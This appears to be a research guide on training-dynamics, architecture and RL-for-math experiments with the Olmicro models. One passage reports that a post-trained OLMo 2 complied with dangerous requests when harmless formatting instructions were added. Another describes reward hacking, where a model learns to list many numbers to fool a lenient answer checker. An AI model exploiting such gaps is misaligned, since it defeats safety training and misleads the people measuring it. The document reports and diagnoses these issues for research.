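To find out when a model learned something, a researcher runs the same test on a series of checkpoints and plots the score against the number of training tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used this design to study the order in which skills emerge in nine models from the OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families. It sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens. A similarly coarse series is a sensible start for Olmicro, since the researcher can then test every saved checkpoint around the point where the score rises. The study left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. Olmicro 275M is less likely to have this problem.

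The test needs a control that separates the ability from simpler patterns. In the cabinet example, a model might learn to give "are" a higher probability after any sentence opening that contains a plural noun. "The key on the cabinets" would expose this, because the right word is "is". If the scores on the two sentences move in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, the model is shifting toward one word in general and has not learned agreement. A real test would use hundreds of such pairs. Running the test on an untrained model of the same design also helps, because its score can differ from the one calculated for random guessing.

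The experiment can also fail because the test is too noisy. If the score changes as much between neighboring checkpoints as over the whole of training, the curve can't show when a change happened. Using more test items or a score based on probabilities usually helps.

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia in a similar way to test whether a model is more likely to memorize text that appears early or late in training. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The memorized passages were spread through the training order about as evenly as chance would produce, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or the end.

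Repeating this with Olmicro takes an extra step because the 2.7B model was pretrained on twelve times as much text as the 275M model. A researcher comparing the two must first use the data files to find passages that both were trained on.

### Branching from a checkpoint

A score that rises during training shows when the model improved but not which text improved it. To test a cause, researchers start two runs from the same checkpoint, change one thing in one of them, and use the other as the control. Ai2's own later checkpoints are a poor substitute for the control run, because a new run may also differ from Ai2's in hardware, software or data order.

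Biderman and colleagues used late Pythia checkpoints to study gender stereotypes. They resumed training from these checkpoints on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The change covered the last 7% of training in most runs and the last 21% in a longer version. The retrained models generally showed less stereotyping on the benchmarks. Since the original text and its order were available, they could attribute the difference to the pronouns.

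Hoyeon Chang and colleagues wrote 120 passages about invented people and things for *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), so that the facts could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. They resumed training Ai2's original OLMo from early, middle and late checkpoints, added the passages to the regular data, and tracked the probability that the model assigned to the facts.

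Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability jumped, then sank again as training continued on other text. The model retained a fact only if it saw the fact again before forgetting it. It forgot facts faster after training on exact copies of a passage than after training on paraphrases. Later checkpoints were no better at learning new facts than earlier ones, though the 7-billion-parameter model was better than the 1-billion-parameter one. Chang and colleagues needed checkpoints from several points in one run to separate the effect of more pretraining from the effect of size.

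Branching works for post-training as well. Ai2 links to outside research on unintended behavior in Olmo by the interpretability company Goodfire. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) that a post-trained OLMo 2 would comply with dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They ranked the preference examples in its training data by how strongly each seemed to push the model toward this behavior. To test whether the top-ranked examples caused the behavior or only correlated with it, they repeated that training stage with changed data. Removing those examples reduced the behavior by 63%, and reversing which answer was marked as better reduced it by 78%.

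A branching experiment has gone wrong if the control run drifts away from the original run for no known reason, or if both branches show the same change. A shared change often appears after a restart with a fresh optimizer, when the loss can rise for a while regardless of the data.

### Comparing two designs

Researchers usually have to train two models from scratch, one with attention gates and one without, to test whether the gates help. A checkpoint's design is already fixed, and switching off a part of a trained model mostly shows how much the rest had come to depend on it. Both models need the same text in the same order and about the same amount of computation. Removing a gate also removes parameters, so researchers have to decide whether to add them back elsewhere. Each design should also have a learning rate that suits it.

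Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 7B differed in learning-rate schedule as well as architecture, although Ai2 called its test of the two a "controlled comparison". According to Ai2's model card, the hybrid used a standard cosine schedule and Olmo 3 used a piecewise one. This matters for the claim that the hybrid reached a given score with far fewer tokens, because a model whose learning rate has already fallen scores better partway through training than one whose rate is still high, even if the two would end with the same score. The smaller runs by Merrill and colleagues avoid this problem because they used identical settings for every architecture.

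The finished models illustrate another problem. After all three stages, Merrill and colleagues report 32.4 in code for the hybrid and 30.9 for Olmo 3, which looks like a modest general lead. The model card has the individual results:

| Code benchmark | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 34.1 | 35.1 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval | 49.1 | 49.0 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek LeetCode | 1.4 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
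| DS 1000 | 20.2 | 21.1 | +0.9 |
| MBPP | 43.6 | 50.3 | +6.7 |
| MultiPL HumanEval | 28.7 | 29.4 | +0.7 |
| MultiPL MBPP | 38.2 | 39.5 | +1.3 |

MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accounts for more than half of the total gain. On the other six benchmarks, the hybrid leads by an average of 0.8 points. With only one run of each model, it is unclear whether the architecture is especially good at MBPP's exercises or this run happened to do well on them.

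Training the same design twice before training two different ones is a good precaution, because it shows how large a gap can arise with no change in design. Google's reproduction of Olmo 3, by Amirkhanyan and colleagues, was a large-scale test of this type. As in that work, the comparison should go beyond the training curve, since two models can follow nearly the same curve and still differ on particular tasks. For Olmicro 275M, a pair of runs on 100 billion tokens takes about 62 processor-hours. A comparison between two designs has failed if the winner changes with the random seed or the learning rate.

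### A worked example: mathematics text in mid-training

Mathematics scores usually rise sharply in mid-training. The cause could be the mathematics in the curated text, the general quality of that text or the falling learning rate. The following experiment with Olmicro 275M would separate the first cause from the other two. It would also test whether mathematics text helps more after more pretraining.

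The experiment starts from the pretraining checkpoints nearest to 106 billion and 212 billion tokens, a quarter and half of the way through pretraining. The final checkpoint is less suitable for testing the second hypothesis because the learning rate has fallen to zero by then, so it would differ from an early checkpoint in learning rate as well as in amount of training. Every run loads only the weights and uses a fresh optimizer, as Ai2's mid-training did, and all runs follow the same learning-rate schedule.

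**Data.** Ai2's mid-training mix for Olmo Hybrid was 28% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% question answering, 8% reasoning examples, 6% instructions and 5% PDFs. If Olmicro's is similar, 25 billion tokens of it contain 4.75 billion tokens of mathematics. In the control runs, web pages of the same length replace the mathematics, which raises the share of web pages to 47%. Some of the reasoning examples and instructions are also about mathematics, so the researcher has to find and replace those too.

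Two checkpoints, two mixes and five random orders of the data make 20 runs. Each run with mathematics is paired with a run without it that uses the same seed and keeps all the other documents in the same order.

The main measure is the loss, in bits per byte, on the correct worked solutions to GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Accuracy is secondary because on its own it could miss a real improvement in such a small model. The researcher also measures reading comprehension and code, where the mathematics should make little difference, and searches the mathematics text for leaked test problems beforehand.

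For each of the five pairs, the gain $d$ is the control's loss minus the loss of the run with mathematics. If $\bar d$ is the average gain and $s$ the standard deviation of the five gains, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm 2.78\,\frac{s}{\sqrt5}$$

Suppose the gains at one checkpoint were 0.021, 0.014, 0.026, 0.018 and 0.021. The average is 0.020 with a margin of about 0.005, which would be clear evidence that the mathematics helped. The second hypothesis needs more evidence because it concerns the difference between two such averages. If the results at both checkpoints were equally noisy, the average gains would have to differ by about 0.007 to support it.

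**Cost.** Scaling down Park's training times for the full runs gives these estimates:

| | 275M | 450M |
|---|---|---|
| B300-hours for 100 billion tokens | 31 | 56 |
| B300-hours for one run of 25 billion tokens | 7.7 | 14 |
| B300-hours for 20 runs | 154 | 282 |
| Time for 20 runs on one eight-processor machine | 19 hours | 35 hours |

Ai2's announcement suggests slightly more processor time. It puts pretraining alone at about a day, which works out to 45 processor-hours for 100 billion tokens and 227 for the whole experiment at 275M. On rented H100s, at the speed and price used above for the full training runs, the 20 runs would cost about $1,200, not including evaluation and failed runs.

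Before running experiments, the researcher should check their setup by repeating the first 1,000 steps of Ai2's mid-training, which takes two processor-hours. They start from the final pretraining checkpoint, use the released settings, and compare the result with the checkpoint Ai2 saved at that step. If the losses differ noticeably, something in the setup is wrong.

Even a clear result would measure only how much better mathematics is than web pages, because web pages replaced the mathematics. Replacing the mathematics with code might give a different answer. If reading and code improved too, the more likely explanation is that the additional web pages were poor. The five seeds also don't capture chance differences in pretraining, because all 20 runs come from the same pretraining run. Repeating the experiment on the 450M model, which comes from a separate pretraining run, would help with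 that.

### Chance differences between runs

*PolyPythias* illustrates how misleading a single run per size can be. Two of its ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in the loss and became outliers. Someone with only one of those two runs would have drawn wrong conclusions about models of that size.

Researchers can estimate the noise in their own test by running it on all ten final PolyPythias models of one size and calculating the standard deviation of the scores. If it is 1 point, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4 points, from chance alone, and only a gap of about 3 points or more is convincing. Olmicro's noise may be different, since it has a different design and was trained for much longer. The method doesn't work for tasks on which Pythia stays at chance level, so researchers have to train additional Olmicro models for those.

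A pattern that appears at all five sizes is also much less likely to be due to chance. If two abilities were equally likely to appear in either order, a given one would come first in all five models only about 3% of the time. This assumes the five runs are independent, which is only partly true if the models were trained on the same text in the same order.

### Stage boundaries and falling learning rates

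When an Olmicro model enters mid-training, the text changes, the learning rate goes back up and the optimizer starts afresh, all at the same step. In the third stage, the inputs also become longer. A jump in a plotted score at one of these boundaries could therefore have several causes. A useful control is a mock mid-training run that uses the new schedule and a fresh optimizer but ordinary pretraining text. Any change that appears in the real run but not in the mock run is due to the curated text. At 275M, a mock run of 25 billion tokens takes about eight processor-hours.

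The falling learning rate causes a less visible problem within each stage. As it falls, the parameters settle, the loss drops and many scores rise. A higher score late in pretraining may therefore reflect an ability the model had long before, hidden by the jitter of large training steps, rather than something it has just learned. To test this, the researcher can start short runs from several earlier checkpoints and lower the learning rate to zero in each. If the ability appears in a run that branched off at 100 billion tokens, the model did not need the later text to acquire it. Three such runs of 20 billion tokens each take less than 20 processor-hours for the 275M model.

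Averaging the parameters of several neighboring checkpoints is an approximation that takes less compute, because it smooths out some of the jitter without any training. It works only if the checkpoints are close enough together that their average is still a good model, which the researcher can check by measuring the averaged model's loss.

### Looking inside the recurrent layers

Many interpretability methods rely on attention weights, which exist in only a fifth of Olmicro's layers. A researcher who searches for the attention head that links the verb "are" to its subject "keys" may find nothing, because a recurrent layer links the two words instead.

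The recurrent layers do have something comparable. With $A_j=\alpha_j(I-\beta_j k_jk_j^\top)$ for the fading and erasing at token $j$, repeatedly substituting the Gated DeltaNet update into itself gives

$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad w_{ti}=\beta_i\,k_i^\top A_{i+1}A_{i+2}\cdots A_t\,q_t$$

The number $w_{ti}$ is the weight of token $i$ in the output at token $t$. In the earlier example, a story opens a door and then closes it. For a query about the door, the weight of the opening is exactly zero, because the later update erased it. Unlike attention weights, these numbers can be negative, and they don't add up to 1. They also give an incomplete picture, since recurrent layers of this type usually blend each token's key and value with those of the few tokens before it. (In the variant that allows negative eigenvalues, the erasing factor changes and the formula has to change with it.)

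Experiments that block information are also harder in recurrent layers. In an attention layer, a researcher can prevent one token from using another without affecting the rest. In a recurrent layer, setting $\beta_i$ to zero stops token $i$ from writing to the memory, but also from erasing what was there. For example, if a door is open and then closes in the text, blocking the closing this way leaves the door recorded as open. The fast kernels for these layers typically return only the outputs and the final memory, so the slower PyTorch version is more practical for reading or changing the memory at intermediate tokens.

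Methods that work on the token vectors between layers don't have these problems. One is to train a small classifier to read a fact from the vectors, such as whether the subject is plural. Another is to copy a vector from one input into the model's processing of a second input and see whether the answer changes. Both can be applied after every layer of Olmicro, recurrent or not, and are a good way to find layers to study more closely.

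### From small models to large ones

A result from Olmicro may be wrong for a model a hundred times as large. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, Stella Biderman and colleagues tested whether smaller Pythia models could predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. When the 70-million-parameter model had memorized a passage, the largest model had too about 95% of the time. But the small model identified only about a fifth of the passages that the large one had memorized, so a developer could not have relied on it to check whether the large model would memorize a particular private document.

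To see whether a result depends on model size, a researcher can develop a test on the 275M model, write down what they expect at 1.4B and 2.7B, and then check. If the effect shrinks steadily with size, it may well vanish in larger models. Studies that only measure existing checkpoints can move on to Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has the same two types of layer and has released checkpoints from all three stages. Branching from those checkpoints takes much more computation. By the six-operations rule, a 25-billion-token run at 7B takes roughly 250 B300-hours, over 30 times as much computation as on the 275M model. A researcher might therefore run only one modified branch and one control at 7B, and use the small models for repeat runs.

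## Training the base models to reason about mathematics

Post-training also starts from a checkpoint, usually the finished base model. Ai2 tried two kinds on Olmicro, both aimed at mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on existing solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. Ai2 says even its smallest models improved substantially with relatively little computation.

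### Learning from solutions or from a checker

A written solution to the question "What is the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5?" might use the fact that the remainders for successive powers of 7 repeat in the pattern 2, 4, 3, 1. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty as pretraining, usually only to the tokens of the solution. It makes every step of the solution more likely, even steps the model would almost never have generated. But it requires good solutions, which now mostly come from a stronger model.

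Reinforcement learning needs only the question and the correct answer. The model samples several solutions, and the checker tests whether each one ends with the answer 1. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely, but it can't reward a solution the model never samples.

Ai2 applied reinforcement learning to the Olmicro base models without fine-tuning them first, a setup researchers call RL-Zero. Wolfe explains in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the setup became popular through DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025.

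### One update with eight answers

Suppose the model samples eight answers to the question and three of them end in 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each answer with the group's average. Ai2 used a version of GRPO for Olmo 3 and very likely for Olmicro too.

A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. In the Olmo 3 version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus this average. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is 0.484 here.

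| Answers | Reward | Advantage, Olmo 3 version | Advantage, original GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| Five wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

The training program then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{t}A_i\,\log p(y_{i,t})$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $p(y_{i,t})$ is the probability the model gives to its token number $t$, and $T$ is the total number of tokens in the eight answers. Every token in a correct answer gets the same push, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a pointless remark. Over thousands of questions, useful steps turn up more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so their pushes accumulate while the others mostly cancel.

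Zichen Liu and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) against dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Measured by the sum of the sizes of the eight advantages, the division raises the weight of a question with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of the weight of a question with four.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability, typically to about 20% above or below its starting value. For example, if a token's probability starts at 0.10, GRPO stops pushing it higher once it reaches 0.12.

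The Olmo 3 recipe is the best available guide to the training questions and sampling settings as well. *OlmoRL / GRPO*, an unsigned summary of it, lists public collections of mathematics questions, including DAPO-Math and OMEGA. Before training, Ai2 sampled eight answers to each question and dropped the questions that the starting model got right more than 62.5% of the time, meaning at least six times out of eight. It sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. (A lower temperature favors the likeliest tokens.)

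Researchers who want to repeat the Olmicro runs can start with the model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math*, which gives the training script. The card's overview lists the data set as Dolci-RL-Zero-Math-7B, but further down the card lists a set of coding questions, probably left over from the coding model's card. The mathematics set's name suggests that Ai2 chose it for a model with 7 billion parameters, so the smaller Olmicro models may need easier questions.

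### What 400 steps achieved

Ai2 trained for only 400 steps. According to Local Model Watch, accuracy on MATH-500 more than doubled at every size. The scores for the largest model were:

| Olmicro 2.7B | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.4% | 77.3% | – |
| AIME 2026 | 1.5% | 14.5% | 35% |
| AIME 2026, problems solved out of 30 | 0.45 | 4.35 | 10.5 |

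For models up to 1.4B parameters, reinforcement learning took less than seven hours on one machine. If this was the same kind of machine as in the pretraining estimates, that is about 1% of the time it took to pretrain the 1.4B model. The hybrid design helps because it uses little memory.

The 40-point gain on MATH-500 is far too large to be noise, since the standard error of each score is about two points with 500 problems. It is also typical for this method. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) found a median gain of 42.9 points across 18 such runs on other base models. It also reports that Olmo 3 7B rose from 52.3% to 84.9% after Ai2's RL-Zero training in mathematics. Olmicro started lower and gained more points, but training eliminated a similar share of each model's errors, 64% for Olmicro and 68% for Olmo 3.

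Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics, because a checker can reject a right answer for its format. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account from inside the Olmo 3 team, warns that this was especially important for the RL-Zero models, which had no earlier post-training. *Inherited, Not Invented* describes an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-32B rose from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500. The base model had scored badly because of the prompt template. Olmicro 2.7B got 37.4% as a base model, and the much larger Qwen model is surely not worse at mathematics.

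A researcher could measure this effect in Olmicro by showing the base model a few worked examples in the required format and reading the answers that the checker still rejects. If many of those answers contain the right number, the true improvement is smaller than 40 points.

### The fine-tuned model and its teacher

After supervised fine-tuning, Olmicro 2.7B scored 35% on AIME 2026, compared with 38.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B. The exam has 30 problems, so the gap is little more than one problem.

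These scores correspond to fractional numbers of solved problems, so they must be averages over repeated attempts. All four AIME percentages are consistent with 32 attempts per problem, a common choice, though other numbers are possible. Averaging reduces the noise from variation between attempts, but not the noise from the choice of problems. For example, a model that always solves seven of the 30 problems, solves another seven half the time, and never solves the other 16 would average 35%. With a single attempt at each problem, its score would have a standard error of 4.4 points, which averaging 32 attempts would cut to 0.8. But its score on a new set of 30 similar problems could easily differ by seven or eight points because of the choice of problems alone. A lead of 3.9 points on one year's exam is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at competition mathematics.

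The jump from the base score is more convincing, because base models rarely solve AIME problems. In one comparison, *Think Twice* (2026) lists 16 base models, of which 13 solved none of the AIME 2026 problems and three solved one each, although at least three of the 16 got more than half of MATH-500 right.

How much credit the base model deserves for the 35% is less clear. Ai2 fine-tuned it on a data set that Local Model Watch calls Dolci 3 Think SFT. If this is the set Ai2 made for Olmo 3, or a close successor, most of its mathematics solutions came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Olmicro then learned by imitating a model about twelve times its size, from the same company that makes the model it nearly matched. This is distillation through text, and it makes the result partly a measure of the teacher. (Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models partly on larger models' outputs,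 so Qwen3.5 4B may well have had similar help.)

A fair test of the base model would fine-tune several base models of about 3 billion parameters on the same solutions, with the learning rate tuned for each. This would still be biased, since some models learn better than others from a given teacher model. When Ai2 put Olmo Hybrid through the Olmo 3 recipe, it did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Interconnects' best guess is that the hybrid was a different enough student to explain this, since most of the early post-training data comes from stronger teachers. Olmicro is also a hybrid, so its 35% may understate what the base model could do with solutions that suited it better.

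### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The Olmicro result could mean that 400 steps taught the model a lot of mathematics, or that the model could already do the mathematics and the training made it do so reliably. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, and much of the argument uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

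$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues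 concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions their base models could already find. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

One objection is that a model can guess the right answer if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, the trained models kept their lead at large $k$ on some benchmarks.

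Another objection concerns the length of training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model could not solve no matter how many attempts it had. The clearest gains were on tasks where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks, the trained model improved little at large $k$, or even did worse.

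In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du got better answers from base models without further training. They sampled answers in proportion to a power of the probability the base model gives them, such as the fourth. If two answers have probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2, the fourth power changes the ratio to about 5 to 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 came close to that of reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares this kind of sampling with trained Qwen and Llama models, and also tries starting the base model's answer with "Alright". According to its subtitle, reinforcement learning contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make".

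*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, several of them at Ai2, reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards did little or nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the Qwen model's habit of often writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were more accurate when they included code, and training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. They suggest that random rewards favor what the model already tends to do because GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change. A token that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while one that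 starts at 0.1 has to stop at 0.12.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues, who had shown that a Qwen mathematics model could complete MATH-500 problems from memory, offered the simpler explanation that the training drew out memorized answers. When they used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards helped. This seriously weakens any claim about reinforcement learning that depends on Qwen's MATH-500 scores alone. But memorization and the coding habit could both have contributed, and either way the ability came from earlier training.

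*Inherited, Not Invented* also tracks another habit, the use of the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. The word stayed almost absent after reinforcement learning in 17 of the 18 runs that started from base models lacking it. The base version of Olmo 3 7B already wrote it about five times per 1,000 tokens, and training raised that to nearly 13. Reinforcement learning evidently amplifies a style of reasoning much more easily than it creates one. Models that never wrote "wait" also became much more accurate, so this amplification doesn't explain the gains in accuracy.

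Most of the improvement was probably already within the base model's reach, because Ai2's run lasted only 400 steps, few compared with the *ProRL* run, and Olmicro had probably seen worked reasoning in mid-training. The AIME result is harder to classify. A base score of 1.5% could mean that the model solves every problem 1.5% of the time, in which case 256 attempts would solve 98% of them. It could also mean that the model solves one problem 45% of the time and the other 29 never, in which case 256 attempts would solve only that one. Reinforcement learning would be drawing out an existing ability in the first case and adding a new one in the second. Because both cases give the same average, someone would have to sample the base model many times to tell which is true.

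### Testing this with Olmicro

Much of the dispute rests on Qwen models, whose training data Alibaba has not released. With Olmicro, researchers can search the training text for benchmark problems, count how often a pattern like "wait" occurs, and begin reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved before or after the model was trained on the curated text. They must do the post-training themselves, since Ai2 released only the base models.

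One useful experiment would be to train the 1.4B model from two checkpoints, the end of pretraining and the end of mid-training, with either correct or random rewards. Three seeds per combination would make 12 runs, which would take at most three and a half days on one machine at Ai2's speed.

If correct rewards brought the earlier checkpoint up to the later one's level, the curated text would not have been essential. If the earlier checkpoint stayed far behind, reinforcement learning was probably drawing on that text. A gain from random rewards would suggest that the MATH-500 score reflects a habit or memorized problems. Ai2 found no such gain in Olmo 3 7B, but Olmicro's data and architecture may differ enough to make the check worth repeating. The researcher should also measure pass@256 before and after every run, because the single-attempt score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

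Earlier projects have already post-trained a model from several points in its pretraining. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and compared three post-training routes from each saved checkpoint. *Math Models*, a collection on Hugging Face, takes a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 15 points in pretraining and puts each through a learning-rate decay, fine-tuning and up to 3,000 steps of GRPO, with a copy saved every 100 steps. Both use a single model size. Olmicro would let researchers test whether the results change between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters without pretraining any models themselves.

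### How these runs go wrong

If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves each question 1.5% of the time, Olmicro 2.7B's base rate on AIME, would get all eight answers wrong on 89% of questions. At 37.4%, its rate on MATH-500, this would happen on only 2%. The share of questions with both correct and wrong answers is therefore worth tracking. If it is low from the start, the researcher can use easier questions, sample more answers per question, or fine-tune briefly on written solutions first. The share also falls late in a successful run, when the model gets most questions right every time and needs harder ones.

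Answers often get longer during training. This can be a good sign, since harder problems take more steps. In Nvidia's *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning*, the team welcomed growth in average length from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 400 steps of raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000. Longer answers are a bad sign if accuracy on separate problems stays flat. The algorithm may be the cause. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half as much penalty per token as one of 1,000. Liu and colleagues showed that this encourages long wrong answers. Dividing by the total length of all the answers, as in the formula above, removes the problem. It is also useful to track how many answers hit the length limit, because the checker usually marks those wrong regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

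A faulty checker is more dangerous because the training curve looks excellent. If the checker accepts any answer that contains the right number, the model can learn to list many numbers. Reward then rises with no improvement under a stricter checker or in the judgment of a person reading the answers. The opposite error, rejecting 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2, slows learning and teaches the model to copy the key's notation. Reading 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers before a run, and again partway through, catches most of these errors.

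Training a model on mathematics can make it worse at other tasks. Rerunning the reading and code groups of OlmoBaseEval after training would show whether this had happened. The risk is greater with fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. The paper attributes this to the model training on its own answers, which keeps it closer to the original model. Olmicro's very long pretraining may add to the risk, which is another reason to fine-tune it at a low learning rate.
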